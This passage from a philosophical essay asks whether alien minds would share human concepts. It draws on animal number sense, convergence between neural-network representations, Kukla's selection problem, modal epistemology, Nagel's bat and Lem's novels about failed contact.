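Insects make a better comparison, because their line split from ours much earlier. *Numerosity as a visual property* (Bengochea and Hassan, 2023) argues that the visual system is involved in estimating numbers in both humans and fruit flies. But flies and humans also share an ancestor, and *Canine sense of quantity* notes that it is still unclear whether different species use the same neural mechanism.

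Even if every group evolved its number sense separately, they all did so among similar things. Bengochea and Hassan say that estimating numbers helps animals find more food and mates and avoid predators, among other advantages. These are mostly separate, countable things. A creature that fed on sunlight and lived alone in thick fog would have less use for number, at least until it began to build things.

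### Separately trained neural networks

Artificial neural networks have no ancestors, so they provide a different kind of evidence. A network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in a space. Two networks trained separately usually assign different positions to the same input. But both may place the same inputs close together, just as the seeing and smelling agents agreed about which room came next.

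In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues treat pictures and texts as projections of a single underlying reality, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains. They predict that networks will represent that reality in increasingly similar ways as the networks grow larger and more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. If the hypothesis is right, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* argues, more capable networks should also become more similar to brains.

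In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues went further and translated between the spaces of different text networks without any paired examples to show which position in one space corresponded to which position in the other. To see how this could be possible, suppose one network puts "dog" and "wolf" 1 unit apart, "dog" and "teapot" 5 apart, and "wolf" and "teapot" 6 apart. Another network has three unlabelled points, with A and B 5 units apart, B and C 1 apart, and A and C 6 apart. The distances match only if A is "teapot", B is "dog" and C is "wolf".

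This works only because the three distances are different. In the first version of the three rooms, the seeing agent could match "bright" with "mint", "smoke" or "fish", and each choice would give a complete translation that preserved the order of the rooms. A hatch between only two of the rooms would remove the ambiguity if both agents could detect it. Jha and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that the networks' spaces are arranged in similar and fairly irregular ways, but it doesn't explain why they are similar.

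Later work has questioned how much converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that as networks become more capable, they represent the relations between inputs more similarly, both among close neighbours and across the whole space. But this trend weakens when the comparison requires distances to match more closely. Similarly, an underground railway map and a street map can show the same connections between stations but different distances between them.

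*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. The paper attributes the remaining agreement to similar designs and similar data, and concludes that it is not evidence of a common model of reality. It also finds that agreement was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

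The untrained models had no knowledge to share, so their high scores are a serious problem for anyone who treats a high score as evidence of shared knowledge. But the comparison doesn't prove that all the agreement after training was there before. Two blank notebooks are more alike than two sets of lecture notes, yet the notes may still agree because both students attended the same lecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports almost no similarity in the first layers of the trained models, where each model divides up text in its own way, and attributes the greater similarity in the middle layers to learning.

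Another difficulty is that larger networks provide more opportunities for accidental matches. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) attributes this challenge to Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). If a score rises with size even for unrelated networks, a rise is not enough to show that large networks are coming to represent the same reality.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose part of a network becomes active for pictures of crows and occasionally for pictures of ravens. It might represent crows and be mistaken about the ravens, or it might represent "crow or raven" and not be mistaken about them. We can't tell which from statistical similarity, since the same question would remain for two networks with identical patterns of activity. The paper suggests looking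 at how a system uses a representation to carry out a task. If a network had to feed crows and leave ravens alone, we could count feeding a raven as a mistake.

Better measures would not solve the problem of human-made data. People wrote the texts and chose what to photograph, usually putting the thing that interested them in the middle of the picture. "Dog" may be close to "wolf" in two networks partly because human writers mention dogs and wolves in similar sentences. Because the networks learn from the same human descriptions, their agreement is weaker evidence of a common structure than agreement between two species that had explored the same planet separately.

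A better test would use learners with different senses and different needs, and data that nobody had selected. A comparison of mammals in *Convergence Without Understanding* suggests what we might find. Many mammals detect edges in similar ways in early vision, which the paper attributes to statistical patterns common to natural images, but their systems for planning and movement differ greatly between species. That would fit the theorems, because species that face the same images but have different goals have reason to detect edges in the same way, but much less reason to choose the same actions. However, mammals inherited much of their visual system from common ancestors, so they too are poor substitutes for independent learners.

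A defender of step 3 can reply that the evidence from animals has a different weakness from the evidence from networks. Crows and other animals may share a number sense because they inherited it from early fish, whereas networks may have learned theirs from human texts and photographs. If both kinds of learner kept arriving at the same distinctions, the agreement would be harder to explain by ancestry or data alone. But the people who made those texts and photographs are animals with a number sense, so a network that learns from their work could pick up the distinction from them.

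## What follows from our ignorance of other minds

Nobody has examined a mind that originated outside Earth, and both sides of the debate try to draw conclusions from this. The optimist argues that we know of no other way to solve hard problems, so every agent must use ours. The sceptic argues that we don't know how likely an alien science is to overlap with ours, so we aren't justified in expecting any overlap.

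An argument from ignorance is good when we would have noticed the thing if it were there. You can conclude that there is no elephant in your kitchen because you would have noticed one, but there are probably millions of bacteria there that you don't know of. Each side therefore has to explain why we would have noticed by now if its view were wrong.

### Two legs, two eyes and fluent English

Minsky came close to the optimist's argument when he defended his seven ingredients of problem-solving by saying that nobody knew of another idea as powerful. In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky parodies a cruder version of this reasoning. He notes that aliens in films and on television usually look like people, and pretends to explain this by convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar solutions to similar problems.

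In his mock proof, an intelligent alien needs hands, so its ancestors must have had four legs and learned to walk on two, leaving it with two legs and one knee on each. Precise handiwork requires binocular vision, so it has exactly two eyes, in a head on top of a torso. It communicates by sound, so it has ears, lips and a throat. A face with these features but no nose would put off potential mates, so it has a nose. It also speaks English, because a species that spoke gibberish would find it hard to build a civilisation.

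Most of these steps start with something an intelligent creature might need, and then treat the human way of meeting that need as the only one. The reasoning proves too much, and Nagel used his example of the nine-year-olds to try to show the same about Davidson's argument. We can't check how many legs intelligent aliens have, but animals on Earth are already counterexamples to several of the steps. An elephant can pick up a peanut with its trunk. An octopus can open a jar with arms that were never legs, and a jumping spider has eight eyes and judges its leaps very well.

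A defender of Minsky could say that the parody is unfair because we know other ways to pick things up, whereas Minsky claimed that we know no other way to solve hard problems quickly. But someone who grew up in a sealed house and had never seen or heard of an animal could honestly say that they knew of no way to pick up a peanut without fingers. Their argument would have the same form as the optimist's, and it would be worthless because they had never had a chance to see an elephant.

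Yudkowsky also has a counterexample to the claim that anything able to build complex machines must have something like emotions. Natural selection builds complex machines and has no emotions. This is a good reply, but Minsky had already set evolution aside because it solves problems so slowly.

### When a failed search is evidence

We can calculate how much a failed search should change our minds. Suppose we want to know whether there is a way to solve hard problems quickly without symbols for objects and causes. Let *p* be the probability we give to this before anyone looks, and let *s* be the probability that a search would find such a method if there is one. The search can fail because it misses a method that exists, which has probability p(1 − s), or because there is nothing to find, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − ps. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method exists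 after the search has failed is therefore

p(1 − s)/(1 − ps).

If *p* is 0.5, then 500 of 1,000 questions like this one have an alternative to find. If *s* is 0.1, the searches find 50 of these and miss 450. They also find nothing in the 500 cases without an alternative. An alternative therefore exists in 450 of the 950 failures, or about 0.47, so a failed search is almost no evidence against one. If *s* is 0.9, the searches miss only 50, and an alternative exists in 50 of the 550 failures, or about 0.09.

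The starting probability also matters. Someone who was 99 per cent sure that an alternative existed should still be about 91 per cent sure after a search with *s* = 0.9 has failed. The optimist therefore needs a good search to persuade an opponent, and even that will not be enough if the opponent began nearly certain.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that *s* is low when we search for other kinds of mind by imagining them. He argues that we can predict other people without fully understanding their brains only because we can use our own brains to imitate theirs, which he calls empathic inference. This works because human brains are similar, so someone who looks for other ways of thinking by asking "what would I do in its place?" will mostly find human ones.

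Having many people search in this way doesn't help much. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 22 failures would be about as informative as one failed search with *s* at 0.9. But if they all overlook the same possibilities, the other 21 failures add almost nothing to the first.

One reader of *Humans in Funny Suits* complains that a general warning against assuming that aliens are like us is nearly useless, because we can respond only by becoming less certain about everything. It would be more useful to know when we are likely to make the mistake, just as someone who learns to distrust their judgement when drunk can trust it more when sober. The value of *s* helps us tell when. Minsky and Bobrow ran every Turing machine with two states and two symbols, so their search could hardly have missed a rival to counting among those machines. They didn't search larger machines,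 so *s* was zero for those.

The history of science suggests that *s* is often lower than people think. Serendip's *The Nature of Science* discusses the problem of unconceived alternatives, which the philosopher Kyle Stanford set out in a 2006 book. Scientists have often settled on the best theory they could think of when nobody had yet thought of a better one that fit the same evidence.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made two such inferences, and only the first was right. In 1846 he could explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus only by an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. In 1859 he attributed a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit to unseen matter closer to the sun, but there was none. The discrepancy arose because gravity does not quite follow Newton's law, and nobody had a theory that accounted for it until Einstein's in 1915.

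Astrobiologists face this problem when they look for signs of life. Life might explain the oxygen in a planet's atmosphere, but sunlight can also produce oxygen by splitting water vapour. In *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology*, Gillen proposes calling something a potential biosignature if life could explain it but researchers have not yet "reasonably explored and ruled out" the alternatives. We could similarly call Minsky's ingredients potential universals of problem-solving, which would commit us to looking for alternatives before we conclude that there are none.

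A proof avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how hard anyone has looked for exceptions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers every agent that meets its conditions, including agents nobody has imagined. The remaining uncertainty is whether the sender meets those conditions.

### Kukla's selection problem

The philosopher André Kukla makes the sceptic's argument in *The One World, One Science Argument* (2008), replying to Sagan's claim that a shared universe leads to a shared science. According to *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), a blog post that explains and criticises the paper, Kukla grants in his main objection that the laws of nature are the same everywhere and that the aliens, whom he calls Aldebaranians, have concepts similar to ours. Rescher's objection depended on their having different concepts.

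Kukla's point is that no civilisation knows every scientific truth. Humans have discovered some and Aldebaranians have discovered some, and these might not be the same ones. He calls this the selection problem. Let OS be the claim that the two sciences overlap, and let X be the hypothesis that they don't. They can't both be true, so

p(X) + p(OS) ≤ 1.

If we give overlap a probability of 0.8, for example, the probability of X can be at most 0.2. But Kukla thinks we have no good reason to call X either likely or unlikely. If we can't give X a probability, we can't give overlap one either, so we can't rely on it.

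Suppose there are a million scientific truths and two civilisations have each found a thousand of them at random. The chance that they have none in common is about 37 per cent. If each has found only a hundred, the chance is 99 per cent, and if each has found three thousand, it is about one in 8,000. These figures depend heavily on how many truths there are, which nobody knows.

However, some truths are much easier to discover than others. Anyone can notice without equipment that a dropped stone falls, but physicists needed a 27-kilometre underground collider to find the Higgs boson. Suppose that 10,000 of the million truths are easy and that each civilisation has found 500 of them. The chance that they share no easy truth is less than one in a hundred billion.

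This calculation assumes that the same truths are easy for both civilisations. Rescher's moles, who might never think of optics, are a reason to doubt that. All these figures are only illustrations. But we have some evidence about what makes a discovery easy and for whom, so we are not completely ignorant about X.

### Four attempts to show that sciences overlap

Kukla considers four reasons to think that X is improbable and rejects them all. The first is that there may be countless scientific truths but only a few fundamental laws, which any advanced science would reach. Kukla replies that there may be no fundamental laws, because every law might depend on a deeper one. Physicists have already gone from atoms to protons to quarks. Or there might be a huge number of fundamental laws, and we don't know that we have found any, let alone that the Aldebaranians have.

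These are good objections, but the two sciences could still overlap at some other level. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* suggests that whatever the Aldebaranians study, we study things on the same scale, because our physics covers everything from the very small to the very large. If their science is good enough to support technology, it must get something right about how those things behave. This argument works better against Kukla than it would against Rescher, because Kukla has granted that the aliens' concepts are like ours. But it doesn't prove that the sciences overlap, since two people with the same concepts can study the same river and learn different things, one about its fish and the other about its floods.

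Another suggestion is that we would at least share mathematics. Kukla replies that the selection problem arises here too, because the Aldebaranians may know different mathematics from ours. The blog post argues that we could probably make some sense of theirs, since humans have developed a great variety of mathematical systems, including inconsistent ones. But Kukla doubts that we already know the same mathematics, which is different from doubting that we could learn theirs. Being able to learn it might be enough for two parties who want to communicate. Even shared arithmetic would not take them very far, though, because there is quite a gap between prime numbers and everyday conversation, as Simons (2021) points out in *A Philosophy of First Contact*.

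The radio solution resembles Lemarchand's argument that we can infer some of the senders' science from their equipment. Kukla objects that the Aldebaranians might not use radio, but this objection doesn't apply once astronomers have received a radio signal. He also objects that organisms could evolve radio organs without knowing anything.

The post replies that signalling between stars is much harder than emitting radio waves, and evolution gives us a good reason to agree. Suppose an animal uses radio to call to others a kilometre away. At 500 light-years, the same call would be about 2 × 10³¹ times fainter. A much more powerful call would take more energy, and natural selection would not favour it for reaching another star, because no reply could arrive for a thousand years. An evolved transmitter that we could detect is therefore possible but improbable, so the pulses are fairly good evidence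 of engineering.

The last suggestion relies on common conditions of life. It assumes that natural selection makes creatures tend to form certain beliefs, so a species surrounded by poisonous green berries might become wary of anything green. It also assumes that some conditions for survival are the same wherever intelligence evolves. Two species would then start out with some of the same true beliefs and build them into their sciences. Kukla accepts neither assumption, although he grants both for the sake of argument.

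The post agrees with him that the argument fails. Lions and capybaras face different problems even though they live on the same planet, and science has repeatedly overturned beliefs that came naturally to us. The post still defends a weaker claim, that aliens will live among objects that move as ours do and will withdraw from harm, as we do when hurt. That is probably true, but withdrawing from harm doesn't show that aliens would have science to share, since bacteria also do it and have none.

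Kukla thinks no other solution could work either, because all we know about the Aldebaranians is that they are intelligent. Humans were intelligent for tens of thousands of years before they developed science, and if the Aldebaranians have no science, there can be no overlap. The post objects that this changes the subject, because Sagan was discussing civilisations that can send messages between the stars. The objection seems right. Before we receive a signal, we may know only that aliens, if there are any, are intelligent, but we would also learn from a signal something about what they can do.

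### Distant stars and an uncontacted island

Kukla's form of argument seems to work against almost any conclusion about things we have not examined directly. We need only find a hypothesis that conflicts with the conclusion and say that nobody knows how probable that hypothesis is.

We can say that a star 500 light-years away shines by turning hydrogen into helium, even though no one has visited it. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte claimed that we would never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in a spectrum, and astronomers were soon identifying elements in starlight. They can now also check whether a star's mass, brightness and colour fit together as the theory of fusion predicts. These checks don't rule out the hypothesis that the star shines by some process nobody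 has thought of, but they make it very improbable, so we don't have to treat its probability as unknown.

We can also draw conclusions about people we have never spoken to. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have driven away almost all visitors, and no outsider is known to understand their language. Nobody has checked whether they have a way to say "no", but linguists have studied thousands of languages and would be astonished to find one without negation.

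The islanders' brains are also very probably like ours. *Humans in Funny Suits* explains that members of a sexually reproducing species can't each have different complex machinery, because the parts a child inherited from its two parents wouldn't fit together. This argument doesn't support any conclusions about Aldebaranians.

Kukla can avoid absurd conclusions about stars and islanders by replying that we have evidence against X in both examples, but none about alien science. But the inequality holds for every pair of incompatible hypotheses, so it can't make the Aldebaranians a special case. His argument then rests entirely on the claim that we have no evidence about X. He would have to show that the precision of the signal and the demands of building a transmitter provide no evidence at all, rather than weak evidence.

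A letter in the journal Inference recommends applying what we know about evolution on Earth to other worlds, as astrophysicists apply laboratory findings to the stars. But astrophysicists can use starlight to correct their mistakes, while we have no alien minds to test our predictions on.

The letter's example is Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin and wrote two books about life on other worlds. He thought that life on Earth depended on our special position in the galaxy, but later astronomy disproved this idea. He also concluded that there was no life on Mars, and he may have been right. He drew both of these definite conclusions from what he knew about evolution, and others could then test them.

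Kukla's argument also limits what his own side can claim. If our ignorance of X prevents us from giving the overlap of two sciences a high probability, it also prevents us from giving X a high probability. Rescher's very low estimate of how often alien technology resembles ours would then be unjustified.

This kind of ignorance is not a reason to stop investigating either. Gillen finds that some theoretical arguments support funding high-uncertainty, high-payoff research, but not high-risk, high-payoff research. The usual distinction is that we can estimate the odds under risk but not under uncertainty. Kukla's agnosticism would put the study of alien communication in the category those arguments support.

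### Infants and chimpanzees

According to *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?*, Kukla also argues that Sagan's search for common ground is superfluous, because infants learn a language from adults without already sharing any topics of discussion with them. "Babies do it all the time", he writes, and he thinks that if they can manage without common ground, we can too.

The post objects that infants share much with the adults around them, including biology and surroundings. They may also have an inborn capacity for language. Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I* explains Chomsky's argument that children hear too few examples to work out the rules of a language from scratch, so their brains must already be organised for the basic rules of language. Diaphanes' *Xenolinguistics* adds that we have no reason to expect an alien language to follow these rules, although Chomsky has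 since suggested that it might.

Experiments with chimpanzees support the post's objection. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers raised the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky among people who used sign language with them. Both learned more than a hundred signs, but most researchers doubt that either learned to combine them by grammatical rules. The comparison with children is imperfect, since Nim spent much less time in a family home than a child does. Still, chimpanzees are our closest living relatives, and they learned far less from human company than an ordinary child would.

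An infant therefore starts with very little common ground and builds more by using the great deal of common structure it already has. This is roughly what the argument from agency requires, so the example supports that argument more than it supports Kukla's position. We don't know whether we have enough common structure with an alien to do the same.

Kukla was much more pessimistic in his book *Extraterrestrials* (2009), which uses Chomsky's account of language learning to argue that humans will never be able to communicate with extraterrestrials. This conclusion is compatible with his remark about infants if learning a language depends on having the right kind of brain rather than on shared topics.

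If Chomsky is right, we might be unable to pick up an alien language as a child picks up English, but it doesn't follow that we could never learn it. We could still try to work it out slowly, as cryptographers work out a code or as Freudenthal expected his receivers to learn Lincos. Physicists learned quantum mechanics this way, though nobody is born with a head start in it.

### The space of possible minds

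Sceptics can also appeal to the number of possible minds. Yudkowsky considers every mind that we could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There could be about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, a number about 300 billion digits long. He says each one is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim about at least one mind to be true.

Yudkowsky advises against claiming that all minds do something and also against claiming that no minds do it. He does not say that two minds with separate origins would have nothing in common. The claim that no alien mind has anything in common with ours is itself a generalization of the kind he warns against, and a single alien able to count would refute it.

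The inference also assumes that a large collection must vary in every respect. Infinitely many computer programs can correctly sort any list of numbers from smallest to largest, because we can always add instructions that do nothing useful. These programs can differ enormously in length, speed and method, but they all put 3 before 5. Adding more programs to the collection can't change this, because a program that put 5 before 3 wouldn't sort correctly and so wouldn't belong in it.

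Minds that build transmitters are a much smaller group than all possible minds. To infer that they have nothing in common, a sceptic would have to show that minds with very different internal structures could build a transmitter. We can't settle this by counting possible minds, just as we can't find out whether all sorting programs put 3 before 5 by counting the programs.

We would also need to know which possible minds are likely to exist. There are 27⁵⁰⁰ ways to fill a page with 500 letters and spaces, and almost all of them are gibberish. But two English-speaking children asked to write a page about their holidays would probably both use the word "went", because they don't choose their letters at random. Minds aren't chosen at random from all possible designs either, since they evolve or something builds them.

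The variety of possible minds matters to someone who claims that every possible agent must share our concepts. The astronomers need only estimate what their sender is probably like. To do that, they would have to know how often evolution and engineering produce each kind of mind, and so far they have seen the results on only one planet.

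## What the limits of imagination show

Because we have minds from only one planet to study, people on both sides often draw conclusions about aliens from what humans can imagine. An optimist may argue that there can't be an agent without goals, causes and objects because nobody can imagine one, while a pessimist may argue that we could never understand an alien because nobody can imagine how it thinks.

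### Failing to imagine something and seeing that it is impossible

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett warns philosophers against mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. His example is Mary, an imaginary scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour without leaving a black-and-white room. Most readers feel sure she will learn something new when she first sees a banana. Dennett suggests that if her captors handed her a blue banana, she might spot the trick at once, because she would know exactly how each colour affects her nervous system. This doesn't prove that she would learn nothing, but readers who find that impossible have probably imagined someone who knows a great deal about colour, which is much easier than imagining someone who knows everything.

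René Descartes, George Berkeley and David Hume all drew conclusions about what is possible or necessary from what we can and cannot conceive. Menzies writes in *Possibility and Conceivability* that philosophers have more recently rejected this link. Stephen Yablo defended a careful version of it in 1993. As *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* explains, his criterion is that we are justified in judging something possible if we can imagine a world that we take to make it true.

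Yablo also distinguishes two ways of failing to meet this criterion. We may find that the claim is false in every world we can imagine, as with the claim that there is a married bachelor. Or we may be unable to tell, as with the claim that there is an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can imagine a computer announcing an exception, but the computer might be faulty, so we haven't imagined a world that we would take to contain one. We also can't see that every world we imagine lacks one. Someone who can't imagine an agent without objects, but also can't see that every agent they imagine has them, is in this second position and has no reason yet to call such an agent impossible.

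Peter van Inwagen's 1998 paper "Modal Epistemology" helps show what would be a reason to think something impossible. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) lists the sources of knowledge about possibility and necessity that he accepts. We can see some simple impossibilities directly, such as a liquid wine bottle. Others follow from mathematics and logic, or from facts about what things are made of, which is how we know that water must be H₂O. The list does not include trying and failing to imagine something.

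### Numbers without 4 and space without Euclid

Minsky's failure to leave 4 out of arithmetic is informative because we can explain why every such attempt must fail. Suppose that a number system has a first number, every number has a next one, no two numbers have the same next one, counting never returns to the first, and we can reach every number by counting from the first. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that all such systems have the same structure. We can match the first number with our 1, the next with our 2, and so on, with nothing left over on either side, so the number after the third always corresponds to our 4.

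The conclusion doesn't follow if we drop one of the proof's conditions. A creature that counts "one, two, three, many" has no 4, but its counting breaks the condition that no number comes right after two different numbers, since "many" comes after both "three" and "many".

Geometers had no proof when they declared that space must be Euclidean. In Euclid's geometry, if a point is not on a given line, exactly one line through the point never meets the given line. In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri tried to prove this by assuming it was false and looking for a contradiction. He derived many theorems, including some about lines that approach each other forever without meeting, but he never found a contradiction. He still rejected the assumption as "repugnant to the nature of the straight line".

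About a century later, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky accepted theorems like Saccheri's as a new geometry. In one model of it, the inside of a circle is the whole of space, and each chord is a complete straight line. Through a point not on a given chord, we can draw many chords that never meet it inside the circle. If rulers shrink in the right way as they approach the edge, inhabitants of this space can never reach it, and they will measure their lines as infinitely long. The model is made of Euclidean lines, so if the new geometry contained a contradiction, Euclid's would contain one too.

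Saccheri had been unable to imagine something that can be drawn on a sheet of paper. A failed search can be evidence, but he was searching for a contradiction, so his long failure to find one was evidence against his own conclusion.

### Agents without goals, causes or objects

The optimist's claim about agents combines three claims, and we have different reasons for each. We can see that an agent without goals is impossible, but only because having goals is part of what "agent" means. Richens and Everitt prove that agents must model causes, but their proof covers only agents that choose well across many changes to their surroundings.

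Nobody has proved anything similar about objects, and we can partly imagine an agent that has no concept of them. One global weather model stores quantities such as temperature and wind at about 900 million points in the atmosphere and calculates how they will change. A hurricane can form in the forecast even though nothing in the program represents hurricanes. An alien might use forecasts like this to decide what to do, without ever dividing its surroundings into objects.

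Minsky could reply that such an alien would need an enormous brain. A sailor who has the concept of a hurricane can avoid one by remembering only where it is and which way it's moving. This is a good reason to expect creatures with limited resources to have concepts of objects, but it is about saving resources, and the optimist could have given it without mentioning imagination.

The sceptic can't yet claim that a builder without objects is possible, either. Being able to predict the weather like this doesn't show that a mind could wind a coil and connect it to a capacitor. Van Inwagen's example is a naturally purple cow. Picturing one doesn't settle whether a cow's genes could produce a purple pigment that ends up in its coat, though most people believe one is possible because they can picture it. He thinks we would have to work out details like these to imagine a purple cow in Yablo's sense.

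Van Inwagen thinks we know many everyday truths about what is possible. *A Defense of Modal Appearances* (McIntosh 2020) quotes his comparison between judging what is possible and judging distances by eye. We judge the distance of trees and houses fairly well, but people who judged the moon's distance by eye thought it was about as far away as the horizon. Claims about strange kinds of mind may be unreliable in the same way.

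*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that the same demand for detail would undermine ordinary claims. I believe my table could have been a metre to the left, but I can't describe that possibility atom by atom. Van Inwagen can reply that people move tables all the time, and whatever happens must be possible. We have no similar record of builders without objects. For now, neither side can settle the matter by trying to imagine such a builder.

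### What it is like to be a bat

Pessimists often rely on *What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel, 1974), which holds that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Bats are almost certainly conscious, but most of them perceive the world mainly by echolocation. They shriek and use the echoes to judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things about as precisely as we do by sight. None of our senses works like this, and Nagel sees no reason to think that echolocation feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

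If I imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in my mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, I learn only what it would be like for me to behave like a bat. Nagel wants to know what it is like for the bat. Imagining gradually turning into a bat doesn't help either, because I can't tell from my present make-up what the later stages would feel like.

Nagel thinks we can infer from a bat's structure and behaviour that it has general types of experience, such as pain, fear, hunger and a three-dimensional perception of what is ahead, but we cannot conceive of their specific character. He expects some conscious beings elsewhere in the universe to have experiences we could not describe even in the most general terms. The philosopher BonJour separates this concern, that we may be unable to acquire the right concepts, from Nagel's other concerns in the essay, such as whether we understand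 how experience could be physical.

Nagel's view also counts against the optimist. He imagines Martians, meaning any intelligent extraterrestrials totally different from us, who try and fail to conceive of human experience. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human, and we know this because we have that experience ourselves. So a mind can have features that an outsider cannot imagine.

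In a footnote, he adds that even to form an idea of what it is like to be a bat, we have to take up the bat's point of view, which we might manage roughly. He isn't denying that we can know what it is like. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine a little of the bat's sonar.

### Structure and behaviour without experience

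Most of what the astronomers want to know doesn't depend on the sender's experience. Nagel sees no comparable obstacle to human scientists learning how a bat's nervous system works, and he says Martians might learn more about our brains than we ever will. A Martian who had no idea what seeing was could understand lightning as an electrical discharge. He writes that members of radically different species could understand the same physical events without understanding how those events appear to each other's senses.

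Experimenters can make a bat perceive an object at a distance they choose, with no idea how the object seems to the bat. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so the echo from an object a metre away returns after about 6 thousandths of a second. In the 1970s, James Simmons and others used this relation between delay and distance to create phantom objects. They picked up a bat's calls with a microphone and played them back after a delay, and the bat responded as if there were an object at the corresponding distance.

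Understanding the sender's arithmetic would be similar. To interpret RIK, the astronomers have to find out whether it means "equals", but they don't need to know how equality feels to the sender. They would have more difficulty if the message described the sender's pains or its perception of magnetic fields. Nagel hopes we could develop an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that beings without those experiences could understand. He thinks the structure of perception would be easiest to describe. For example, we can tell someone blind from birth that orange lies between red and yellow, and that nothing looks both red and green all over. He expects we would eventually reach "a blank wall", but we would have communicated some of the content before then.

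### Understanding what we cannot picture

Descartes noticed in 1641 that we can understand things we cannot picture. Nobody can picture a thousand-sided polygon clearly enough to tell it from one with 999 sides. But we can calculate that the interior angles of the thousand-sided polygon add up to 998 × 180, or 179,640 degrees, and that removing a side would reduce the total by 180 degrees.

We can't picture four-dimensional figures even vaguely, but we can reason about them by describing each point with four numbers instead of three. The corners of a cube with sides of length 1 can be given coordinates that are all 0 or 1, so a four-dimensional cube has 2⁴ = 16 corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between opposite corners is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

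This kind of reasoning can also correct our imagination. If you fit four circles of radius 1 into the corners of a square with sides of length 4, a circle in the middle that just touches all four has a radius of √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In three dimensions, eight balls fit into the corners of a cube, and the ball in the middle has a radius of √3 − 1, or about 0.73. In *n* dimensions, the radius is √*n* − 1. In four dimensions, the middle ball is as big as the others. In ten, its radius is about 2.16, so it sticks out through the sides of the box, though most people would have thought that impossible.

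These examples show that we can understand things we can't picture, but they make understanding aliens look easier than it may be. Mathematicians learned to reason about ten dimensions by extending rules from two and three. An alien way of thinking might not extend anything familiar, and we would have to work out its rules from what the alien did.

### Lem's scientists

Stanisław Lem wrote several novels about people who try and fail to communicate with aliens. In *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists receive a signal from space that they can't read, and they never establish for certain that it is a message. The narrator thinks they overestimate how much they have gained from it, and he mocks "the myth of our cognitive universality", the belief that we are ready to understand information from anywhere. If the signal is a message, it is like the plan of a cathedral sent to australopithecines,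 who had no concept of what it described.

In *Solaris* (1961), the alien is an ocean that covers a planet. Simons describes how scientists first try to make contact by lowering electronic equipment into the ocean. The ocean remodels the equipment, and the instruments record many signals that nobody can analyse. Sometimes the instruments almost explode and sometimes they record nothing, and the ocean never reacts the same way twice. Generations of researchers build a discipline, solaristics, without reaching one undisputed conclusion.

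Readers disagree about what goes wrong. Doubinsky (2022) reads the novel as depicting a permanent failure of language as a tool of knowledge, in which reason, deduction and experience are all inadequate. Culture.pl blames the scientists, tracing their defeat to human culture and mentality. One character says that people are looking for mirrors, not other worlds. *Las razones del silencio cósmico* similarly reads two of Lem's novels as showing that the problem of contact lies partly in ourselves.

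Culture.pl supports its reading with real cases of people who missed what they didn't expect. In a 1999 experiment, people watched a film and counted how often some students threw a ball. About half the viewers didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit who stopped mid-frame and thumped their chest. Astronomers had photographed Pluto 14 times before Clyde Tombaugh discovered it in 1930. From 1978 an American satellite measured the ozone hole over Antarctica, but for years nobody acted on the data. According to Culture.pl, the computers treated very low readings as errors.

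These cases are good evidence that we could miss a strange signal, but poor evidence that we would never understand it. People who watch the film again see the gorilla. After British researchers reported the loss of ozone in 1985, scientists went back to the satellite's tapes and found the record. If the failure in *Solaris* is of this kind, better scientists might have succeeded, and the ocean is not an example of an incomprehensible agent.

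*Fiasco* (1986) is even less clear-cut. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Stanisław Lem calls it an assault on "human cognitive pretensions". A human expedition tries to make the inhabitants of another planet talk, partly by destroying their moon. The inhabitants eventually let an ambassador land, and the humans threaten to bomb the surface if he doesn't report back by a deadline. He discovers that some mounds like termite hills are the inhabitants, but he loses track of time, and the humans carry out their threat.

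In *Fiasco*, the humans negotiate with the inhabitants without knowing what they look like. Their arrangement makes sense only if both sides understand what a visit, a deadline and a threat are. This counts against Simons's view that the novel suggests the two sides have no common frame of reference. The inhabitants die because of an ultimatum, which is a failure of judgement more than of understanding.

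### Concepts that take work to build

Simons thinks that Lem's pessimism goes too far, because we might still develop the right concepts for an alien even though we may not have them now. His main evidence comes from the history of science. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current could turn a compass needle. The forces that physicists knew best pushed or pulled along the line between two bodies, but the needle turned to point across the wire, in opposite directions above and below it. According to the historian Friedrich Steinle, researchers at first had no concepts for stating such results in general terms. André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday had to vary the experiments in many ways before they knew what questions to ask.

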